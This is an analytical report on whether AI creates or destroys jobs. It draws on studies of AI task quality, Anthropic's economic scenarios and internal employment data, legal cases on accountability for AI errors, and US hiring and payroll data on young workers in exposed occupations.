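The reinstatement effect helps workers only if people do the new tasks. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), from a research group that forecasts technological disruption, accepts that AI will create jobs but argues that AI and robots will soon do those jobs too. It uses chess as an example. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a computer was stronger than either alone. Within about two decades, chess engines had become so good that a human partner only hindered them. RethinkX expects a similar period of partnership between people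 and machines at work, lasting perhaps ten years. It expects that in the 2040s machines will be able to do virtually everything as well as people and far more cheaply.

The logic is sound but limited. Earlier machines created work for people because they could do only a few things, and a general-purpose technology weakens that protection. The dates are much less certain. Chess can also support the opposite view, since engines have long been stronger than any player, yet professionals still make a living because audiences want to watch people. Some work will survive for that reason, although RethinkX doubts there will be enough of it to employ billions.

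AI agents, which work through a series of steps on their own, pose a more immediate problem for the hopeful premise. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone or with AI's help, or AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain.

A market report might take five steps: collecting figures, cleaning them, analysing them, drawing charts and writing the text. If AI can do everything except the analysis, a person has to check the figures, analyse them and hand the result back. Once AI can do the analysis too, it can produce the whole report without those handovers, and the person only reads the end product. Agents can now complete long software projects in this way, so intermediate steps that are hard for AI are becoming a less reliable source of human work.

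### How quickly AI reaches adequate quality

How long the remaining tasks stay with people depends partly on how fast AI improves at them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from MIT's FutureTech research group. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET that people do at least partly in text, collected up to two realistic examples of each, and had 41 language models produce answers. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

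Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, about 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. Success rates ranged from 50 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in the text-based part of installation and repair work.

AI's success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took people ten times as long. Earlier work on software and research tasks had found a much steeper drop, which would mean that AI suddenly masters whole groups of longer tasks as it improves. Mertens and colleagues call that pattern a "crashing wave" and their own finding a "rising tide".

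The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most of the tasks will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, or 85 to 96 per cent if the work must match the quality of an average worker's. The researchers describe this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models they tested are now more than a year old.

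Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported on an earlier version of the study in April and concluded that AI would not replace workers en masse. The study measured the quality of answers, not employment, so it cannot support that conclusion. Mertens and colleagues think substantial disruption is possible in the near future, and one of them told MIT Sloan that "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step." Gradual progress gives governments and workers time to prepare, but progress across nearly all text-based work also leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

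Rising success rates can also make a job that is safe now much less safe later. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that must all go right, and AI's errors are independent. If AI succeeds at each task 70 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to about 28 per cent when the success rate per task is 88 per cent, and about 74 per cent when it is 97 per cent. An employer who needs a person to catch failures at the 70 per cent rate may need far fewer people at 97 per cent.

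Real jobs are harder than the test in some ways. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models did not have to open files, use software or talk to colleagues over several days. The sample also left out tasks where AI was unlikely to cut the time needed by at least 10 per cent. Even models that answer very well will replace little work if firms find them too expensive or difficult to install.

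### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues applied the task model to the American economy to see how employment would change under different assumptions about AI. They divided workers into knowledge workers, who make up 62 per cent of the total, and everyone else, whose tasks AI does not affect. In the model, people who lose knowledge work have to look for other jobs, and unemployment rises while they search.

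| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use that automates the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of looking for work outside one's own group of occupations, relative to within it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
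| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| Size of the economy compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge jobs compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12 per cent of the economy's work (40 per cent of 30 per cent). It automates three quarters of that, or 9 per cent of all work. One new task is created for every four automated, which adds back a little over 2 per cent, so people lose nearly 7 per cent of their tasks on balance. Most displaced workers find other jobs by 2030, and unemployment rises by less than a percentage point.

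Unemployment stays within its historical range in the modest and substantial scenarios because firms use AI for only a small part of the work, new tasks replace some of the old ones, and most displaced workers manage to change occupation. In the extreme scenario, it rises above that range to 11.9 per cent because AI spreads quickly, automates nearly every task it is used for, creates no new tasks for people and forces many knowledge workers to look for unfamiliar jobs. The annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis was just under 10 per cent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it rapidly. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

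The extreme scenario is also evidence against a16z's accusation. The economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, so the scenario does not assume a fixed amount of work, yet nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Total income from work is about the same as without AI, and almost all the additional income goes to the owners of capital.

The fall in knowledge jobs depends partly on an assumption about demand. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, so when AI reduces the labour a task needs, only half of the saving goes into doing more of that task. This is the row of the earlier table in which 100 workers become 77. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and a value above 1 would draw workers towards the tasks that AI helps them do. Some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at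 all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and the fall in spending that mass layoffs might cause, both of which would make matters worse for workers. It also excludes the demand for labour from building data centres, which would help workers.

Unemployment is higher in all three scenarios than it would be without AI, so none of them shows AI creating jobs on balance. This is partly because the model keeps the number of people who want a job the same with and without AI, so AI could add jobs only by reducing unemployment below its normal 3.8 per cent. The model also cannot show permanent mass unemployment, because in it other occupations eventually absorb everyone.

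Korinek and colleagues found one case in which more people have work than would without AI. In the extreme scenario, they normally assume that knowledge workers' pay takes time to fall. When they let pay adjust immediately, unemployment drops to 3.1 per cent, but knowledge workers earn 42 per cent less than they would without AI.

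## Whether AI makes human accountability more valuable

A task may stay with a person even after AI can do it well, because a court, a client or a regulator wants somebody to be accountable for the result. The last premise of the hopeful argument is that people who can take this responsibility should become more valuable as AI does more of the work.

Accountability is easy to confuse with other things that usually come with it. An engineer who signs off the design of a footbridge also checks the calculations for mistakes and judges whether a wider safety margin is worth the extra steel. If the bridge fails, a court can hold her liable. The town council also trusts the design partly because a named person with a reputation to lose has signed it. These roles can be separated, since software could do the checking while she stays liable, or her firm could take on the liability while she goes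 on checking. Evidence that her judgment is becoming more valuable therefore doesn't show that her accountability is too.

The argument is that AI lowers the cost of producing work, but someone has to answer for that work and AI cannot. People who can answer for it therefore become scarce relative to the amount of work, and earn more. Higher pay for these people comes with net job creation only if employers also add more jobs for them than the number of people whose work AI takes over.

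### Why cheap output can make judgment valuable

When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and demand rises for whatever they use with it. Cheaper flights, for example, increase demand for hotels. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to AI, which they treat as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) explains that, on their account, a decision needs a prediction, but also a set of possible actions and a judgment about what each outcome is worth.

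Suppose a lender earns £1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £9,000 on a default. It should lend whenever the chance of default is below 10 per cent. AI can estimate that chance for each applicant, but somebody has to decide how bad a default is, including whether the harm to the borrower counts. Because AI lowers the cost of each prediction, the lender can consider loans it never used to assess, so that judgment affects more money and becomes more valuable. But the lender doesn't need more people to make it, because once somebody has set the 10 per cent threshold, software can apply it to a million applicants.

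A 2019 paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, called AI's effect on work ambiguous. It described four possibilities, and only the last two support the hopeful case. AI can replace people in tasks that are purely prediction, such as a paralegal's legal summaries. Better prediction can make it worthwhile to automate the rest of the decision as well. It can also increase the need for expert judgment, as when emergency doctors get faster and more accurate diagnoses. Finally, it can make some tasks feasible for the first time.

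In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think the scarce resource will be verification, meaning people's capacity to check what AI agents have done and take responsibility for it. They doubt that judgment will remain a human speciality, because agents that plan and learn are acquiring it too. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, they expect higher rewards for people and firms willing to accept liability for machine output.

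The model supports the premise that AI makes human accountability more valuable, but it also implies that firms will often skip human checks. Suppose a review costs £60, and one in 100 AI-drafted contracts contains an error that would cost the firm £2,000. The expected loss is £20 per contract, so the firm saves money by not reviewing them. If customers bear most of the damage, the firm has even less reason to pay for a review. A shortage of human checking can therefore lead to unchecked work instead of vacancies for checkers. Catalini and colleagues consider this a danger to the whole economy and want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm.

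Firms can also use AI to check AI. Hill hypothesizes that if machine evaluation became cheap enough for a company to check every transaction instead of a 10 per cent sample, companies might use far more evaluation. Human checkers would not necessarily have more work, because they might see only the cases that the software flags.

Adding more AI checkers provides less assurance than their number suggests. In a study that Hill cites, nine leading language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This is a good reason to keep people involved where mistakes are expensive. But Hill points out that a policy can authorise actions in advance. For example, a manager who lets software approve any refund that its checker scores above 95 per cent can authorise thousands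 of refunds in an afternoon.

### Who answers when AI is wrong

Courts have so far agreed that AI cannot be held legally responsible for its actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

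The hopeful argument depends on a person being held accountable, but in this case a company was. No employee had approved the chatbot's reply, and the ruling did not require Air Canada to have employees approve future ones. The airline could hire people to check replies, improve the chatbot, or pay the occasional claim, which may well be the cheapest option at 800 dollars a claim.

Professionals are in a different position, because the law often holds them personally accountable. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had stood by the citations after the other side questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Courts in several countries have since dealt with hundreds of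 similar filings.

These cases show that a lawyer's signature still has consequences, but they do not create a new job. The duty to check citations existed before ChatGPT, and one lawyer can sign ten briefs as easily as five. Software can also do much of the checking by looking up each citation in a database of real judgments. The lawyer would then still be liable for the citations but spend less time checking them.

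The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring human involvement. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

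The number of oversight jobs depends mainly on how many systems or decisions one person may oversee, and the Act generally sets no limit. It makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under a rule like that, the amount of human work rises with the number of decisions. Without one, a bank can appoint a single qualified overseer for a system that handles all its loan applications in the country.

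A person can also carry the blame without having much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her description fits a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that they had been looking at a phone. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention.

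An employer may want someone in this position, but mainly to have a person to blame, so the demand is weak evidence that human skill is gaining value. Workers who understand the risk will ask for more money to accept it. Those who don't, or who have few other choices, may accept it for ordinary pay.

### Whether someone else can carry the liability

Employers already carry much of the accountability for work, since they usually have to pay for harm their staff cause on the job. Insurers take over part of the employer's risk, and AI suppliers can do the same. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against certain copyright claims.

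Catalini and colleagues expect accepting liability for AI's work to become a business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Suppose a supplier prepares 100,000 tax returns with AI, and one in 200 contains an error that costs £2,000 to fix. The expected cost of errors is £10 a return. If a human review costs £40, the supplier can guarantee the results for an extra £15 and undercut any accountant who checks each return by hand. The supplier is then accountable for every return, as the hopeful argument requires, but doesn't need to employ anyone to review them.

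Insurance works best when losses are frequent, moderate and easy to price. AI errors may not be like that, because one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. In late 2025, some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude losses involving AI from business policies. Firms that cannot buy cover have more reason to keep human reviewers, and insurers that do offer it may require them.

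People cannot pass some consequences to an insurer, such as a prison sentence or the loss of a medical licence. Patients and clients may also want a person who will explain a decision and take responsibility for it, regardless of who pays if it goes wrong. The accountability premise is therefore most plausible for doctors, lawyers, auditors and others in licensed or highly trusted positions, who make up a minority of workers.

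### What changed inside Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a company that has reorganised its work around AI. They used the company's employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, calendars, internal messages, a staff survey and interviewers' scorecards, and spoke to 17 employees. They think Anthropic could be an early indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere.

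By August 2026, agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour the staff worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The researchers added up the running time of these agents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. The ratio therefore compares hours and does not measure how much of the useful work agents did.

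Output also rose, with engineers saving about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate AI's effect from the company's growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, following the same people over time. Output rose after adoption, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by hand. Wilmers and colleagues caution that engineers chose when to adopt the tools and that more code isn't necessarily better code. Outside engineering, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, describes an account manager who estimated that Claude had automated about 20 per cent of their routine work and another employee who was meeting clients 30 per cent more.

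People became the bottleneck. Agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in these sessions waiting for someone to respond, reported Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The researchers also calculated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, compares the results with a 40-hour week:

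| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

In an earlier Anthropic study, quoted in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, one engineer imagined a future of "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Engineers don't have time to read most of what their agents produce. They don't need to read every word, since tests can catch many faults in code. But an engineer who is accountable for all of it is responsible for a lot of work that nobody has read, which brings the job closer to Elish's crumple zone.

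Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another and building tools to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' sessions with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the latter figure as a share of employees' time, but the researchers classified a sample of 2,000 chat summaries and did not measure how employees spent their working day. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

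In the scorecards for technical jobs, interviewers began to write more about autonomy and judgment and relatively less about expertise in a particular field. For other jobs, they put more weight on understanding customers and commitment to the company's mission, 华尔街见闻 reports. This supports the claim that judgment is gaining value in technical work, at least in what hiring managers say they want. The scorecards don't show whether they pay more for it.

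Hochstein, who writes about software and safety, was surprised to read that the company now had 17 engineers for every product manager and that the ratio was rising. Product managers decide what a team should build, so he would have expected them to get busier as code became easier to produce. Perhaps engineers now make more of these decisions. If so, judgment has become a larger part of an existing job without creating a new one.

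### Fewer juniors in a growing company

Since early 2025, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, and their share of all technical staff from 21 to 14 per cent. The shares in other departments have hardly changed, according to Park. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering reported hiring less because of AI.

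Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a company that tripled in size within a year. Technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the total, but their number rose sharply. If Anthropic had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people while these shares changed, it would have gone from about 128 junior technical employees to about 235. This is a rough estimate because the dates behind the figures do not match exactly, but the number of juniors probably rose even as their share fell. It is less certain how the number of juniors hired changed. Their share of technical hires fell to a third of its old level, so fewer juniors joined unless technical hiring at least tripled.

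Anthropic is growing quickly because customers want AI, so it is a poor guide to companies that use AI but don't sell it. An insurer that adopted the same methods without a boom in sales could not count on needing more staff. Even Anthropic has grown with comparatively few people. Its revenue per employee is two to four times what Google and Meta had at the same age, after adjusting for inflation.

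According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that Anthropic's study took the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares and that no outside auditor had checked it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results because Anthropic published no raw data. These points call for caution, especially about the productivity figures. Wilmers and colleagues also admit that Anthropic's measures to protect staff do nothing for juniors it never hires, an admission from which the company has less to gain.

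### How review can gain value while reviewers lose hours

Suppose a consultancy produces 100 reports a month, and a senior consultant spends 60 minutes reviewing each one, or 100 hours in total. AI then raises output to 500 reports a month and cuts each review to 10 minutes by marking the doubtful passages. Reviewing them now takes 500 × 10 = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. Each hour of review covers six reports instead of one, so it is worth more to the firm. The firm could double the consultant's hourly pay, but it needs 17 per cent fewer hours of review.

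As in the example of the ten-person team, demand has to grow more than productivity for jobs to increase. If reviews became six times as fast, the firm would need more review hours only if it produced more than 600 reports a month. If reviews still took an hour, 500 reports would need 500 hours, and the firm would have to hire more reviewers. So if AI does make human accountability more valuable, that can support jobs where checking stays slow and customers want much more of the product.

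The people who used to write the reports matter more to the total. If each report took nine hours to write, the consultancy needed 900 hours of writing and 100 of review. With AI doing the writing, only the 83 hours of review remain. To get back to 1,000 hours of work through review alone, the firm would have to sell 6,000 reports a month, 60 times as many as before. Some of the writers might move to other work that the firm could not afford before, but those jobs would not come from accountability.

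### How beginners would learn to answer for work

Gogia's worry about losing the path into a job applies directly to reviewing AI's work, since the people whom employers trust to do it mostly learned by first doing that work themselves. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop" and describe it with an equation for the growth of human experience:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (P + σM)^(1−γ) − d × S

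S is the stock of experience, E is time in education, P is time practising on real work and M is time on simulated work. σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely simulation matches real work, while γ is the weight of theory in learning the job. δ is the rate at which people gain experience, and d is the rate at which they lose it.

Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so that γ is 0.5, and nobody uses simulation. If AI cuts beginners' practice to a tenth of its former level, the inflow of new experience falls to 0.1^0.5, or about 32 per cent, of what it was. The stock of experience eventually shrinks by the same proportion. More education can offset some of the loss, but it would have to increase tenfold to offset all of it.

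Simulation could be more practical. AI can generate realistic cases for a trainee auditor or surgeon to work through, including rare ones that might take years to come up at work. If simulated practice is half as good as real practice, each lost hour of real practice takes two simulated hours to replace. Somebody also has to pay for that time. When a junior lawyer learns by reviewing documents for a client, the fees help cover the lawyer's salary, but a simulated review brings in no fees. A firm that pays for the training may then lose the lawyer to a rival that didn't.

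Signs of this problem appeared at Anthropic before the drop in junior hiring. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53. According to Interview Query, one said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because people asked Claude first. Juniors may well get faster answers that way, but senior colleagues no longer see what juniors have misunderstood, and juniors no longer see how an experienced engineer decides what to worry about. Early-career respondents to the April survey worried more than others about displacement, perhaps with good reason.

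Anthropic's own remedies mostly help people who already work there. The company gives employees shares, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves staff into new roles. A team that used to write short texts for its website now writes instructions and tests for Claude. Token Runner reports that Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, and that they call for government support for retraining and incomes.

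Hochstein warns that too little junior hiring could eventually leave the industry short of senior engineers. Employers would still need someone to answer for the work, so those who remained could command very high pay. Human accountability would then be more valuable partly because fewer people were qualified to provide it.

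## What employment and hiring data show

Employers will eventually hire more people if AI leads them to want more, whether to take responsibility for its work or to do something new, and will lay people off or stop replacing those who leave if it leads them to want fewer. By late 2026, economists could look for both effects in four years of American data since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found weaker hiring of young people in some occupations and a boom in building data centres, but have not been able to measure AI's net effect on total employment.

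### Total employment with and without AI

To find AI's net effect, economists have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without it, because nobody can observe that economy.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), about 163.6 million Americans had work in November 2026. This official count would be the same whether AI had added about 200,000 jobs, because 163.4 million people would have had work without it, or removed about 300,000, because 163.9 million would have.

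Low unemployment doesn't prove net job creation either. The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, but the number of people with work also fell, by 123,000. The rate went down because the labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. An unemployed graduate who stops applying for jobs and goes back to university lowers the rate without being hired, as does a jobseeker who retires. Part of the change may also be statistical, since the Bureau normally updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months, and the share of adults in the labour force has barely moved since January.

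The Bureau's separate survey of employers is more positive. It shows an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October, or about 800,000 in total, followed by a loss of 6,000 in November. The employer survey counts jobs on payrolls, so a nurse with two employers counts twice, while the household survey counts people and includes the self-employed. A gain or loss of a few hundred thousand jobs from AI would be smaller than the gap between these two official measures of employment.

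Job losses alone don't refute the hopeful argument. A recession could eliminate two million jobs in a year when AI added 200,000, and new jobs elsewhere could outnumber even those lost to AI.

In their March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory expected AI's effects to be hard to separate from those of trade policy and the business cycle. AI may be more like the internet or the growth of trade with China than the pandemic, which was so sudden that nobody needed sophisticated statistics to see its effect on unemployment. They note that a well-known study once classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily a decade later. Economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports cost.

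Since that comparison is missing, most researchers instead compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't. This is a sensible way to look for displacement, but it measures the difference between the two groups, not the net change in jobs. If employment grows by 3 per cent in exposed occupations and 8 per cent in the others, AI may have reduced growth in the exposed occupations by 5 points and had no effect elsewhere. Or it may have raised employment in both groups, but by more in the less exposed one, because cheaper software left customers with more money to spend on builders and restaurants. The gap is 5 points in both cases, even though total employment fell because of AI in the first and rose because of it in the second.

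### Unemployment among the most exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, meaning those whose work Claude is seen doing most, with unemployment among the 30 per cent who had none. The two rates had moved similarly since the pandemic. After ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed workers rose slightly relative to the other group's, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

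The result rules out a catastrophic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. American unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and a similar doubling among exposed workers, from 3 to 6 per cent, would be easy to see.

A smaller loss could still go unnoticed. The most exposed quarter of the workforce is more than 40 million people, so a 1-point rise in their unemployment rate would mean over 400,000 more of them out of work. That is not far below the half a million jobs that American finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate in 2026. Some losses would not appear in the unemployment figures, because displaced workers may retire, study or take a worse job.

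Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, examined whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually quickly, as they would expect if AI were restructuring the economy. Massenkoff and McCrory report that as of October 2025 the changes were unremarkable. This is further evidence against a sudden upheaval, but it is weak evidence about the total number of jobs, which can rise or fall while the mix stays the same.

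In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on why large job losses had not appeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory had updated the comparison with newer data and still found no worsening for exposed workers relative to others. The wider labour market also looked healthy to him, with unemployment at 4.2 per cent in June, roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age close to its highest level in decades.

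McCrory explained this by saying that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged", so a model can be excellent at one task and poor at the next. He found no occupation in the government's list in which Claude handles every task. He also pointed out that people with more expertise succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake, which gives employers a reason to keep them.

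This explains why few occupations have vanished, but not why employers would keep the same number of people in them. McCrory noted that hiring of young people into roles exposed to AI had slowed over the past year. He also accepted that the outlook would be different if AI began to automate innovation.

A simpler explanation for part of the calm is that most workplaces have not started using AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites official survey figures showing that 25 per cent of American establishments used it by late 2026, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. The share of workers affected is probably higher, because the survey counts all establishments equally, regardless of size. Adoption was also 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so a quiet labour market in 2026 is weak evidence that it will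 be quiet in 2028.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs are less reassuring than McCrory. According to Lichtenberg, they found that outside manufacturing, industries that used more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and that the relationship was statistically significant. They also saw signs of lower employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They compared industries by how much their firms use AI, while McCrory compared occupations by how much of their work Claude does, so both results may be right. A weak industry may also adopt AI to save money, in which case AI would not have caused the weakness.

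### Young people in exposed occupations

The best evidence of a change concerns people at the start of their careers. Massenkoff and McCrory followed workers aged 22 to 25 from month to month in the household survey. The monthly rate at which these workers started new jobs in occupations with no exposure stayed at about 2 per cent, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for the most exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. There was no such drop among workers over 25.

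Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had far more data for *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022.

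Overall, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15 per cent in the data for July 2025.

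The shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did for young workers elsewhere. Employers adjusted the number of people they employed rather than basic pay. Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors also make up a smaller share than before of the technical staff Anthropic recruits.

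#### How much of the gap AI caused

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and employers generally became slower to hire and fire. A slowdown in hiring hurts newcomers most because they don't yet have a job to keep. The researchers therefore checked how much other characteristics of an occupation could explain the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

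| What the researchers adjusted for | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Education explains about half of the gap and interest rates almost none. After all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that young graduates have had a bad few years and that exposed occupations happen to employ many graduates.

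However, AI might itself be the reason graduates have struggled. Language models are good at formal, written-down knowledge, which is also what universities teach. Adjusting for education could therefore remove part of AI's effect along with whatever else has affected graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which the sceptic's account doesn't predict.

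The timing is also ambiguous, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic. But the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, so their later decline was not simply a return to normal. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The most persuasive evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. The researchers used Anthropic's data on whether Claude automates each occupation's tasks or helps people do them. Young people's employment fell where automation was common, by about 10 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ) in automation. Where Claude mostly helped people, there was no comparable fall, and workers over 40 did slightly better. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote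 work would not obviously produce this pattern. AI probably explains some of the 19 per cent, but the data can't yet show how much.

#### What the gap means for the number of jobs

The 19 per cent measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in other occupations, not the share of their jobs that has been lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten of the first group become electricians instead of programmers. Exposed occupations now have 90 workers and the others have 110, so the exposed group is 18 per cent behind by the Stanford measure, but all 200 people still have work.

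In the payroll data, the fall in exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving a decline of 1.9 per cent. Young people still did worse than older workers, whose employment grew in every age group, by as much as 11 per cent for those aged 35 to 40.

The missing jobs are also a small share of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations at the start. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to at most about 12 jobs for every 1,000 in the sample, while total employment rose by about 60 per 1,000.

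The ADP sample overrepresents larger firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The main analysis also covers only firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out every business that opened after January 2021. If AI's contribution to employment comes mainly through new firms, the Stanford sample would miss most of it.

Other studies have had mixed results. Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found that employment rose in sectors with more exposure to AI, which is the most favourable result for the argument that AI creates jobs on net. Comparing sectors can capture changes that comparing occupations misses, such as a software company hiring fewer junior programmers and more salespeople. But the data end before AI agents came into wide use. Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs in California that exposed workers with degrees were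 more likely to be laid off, so reduced hiring may not be the only way AI is affecting employment.

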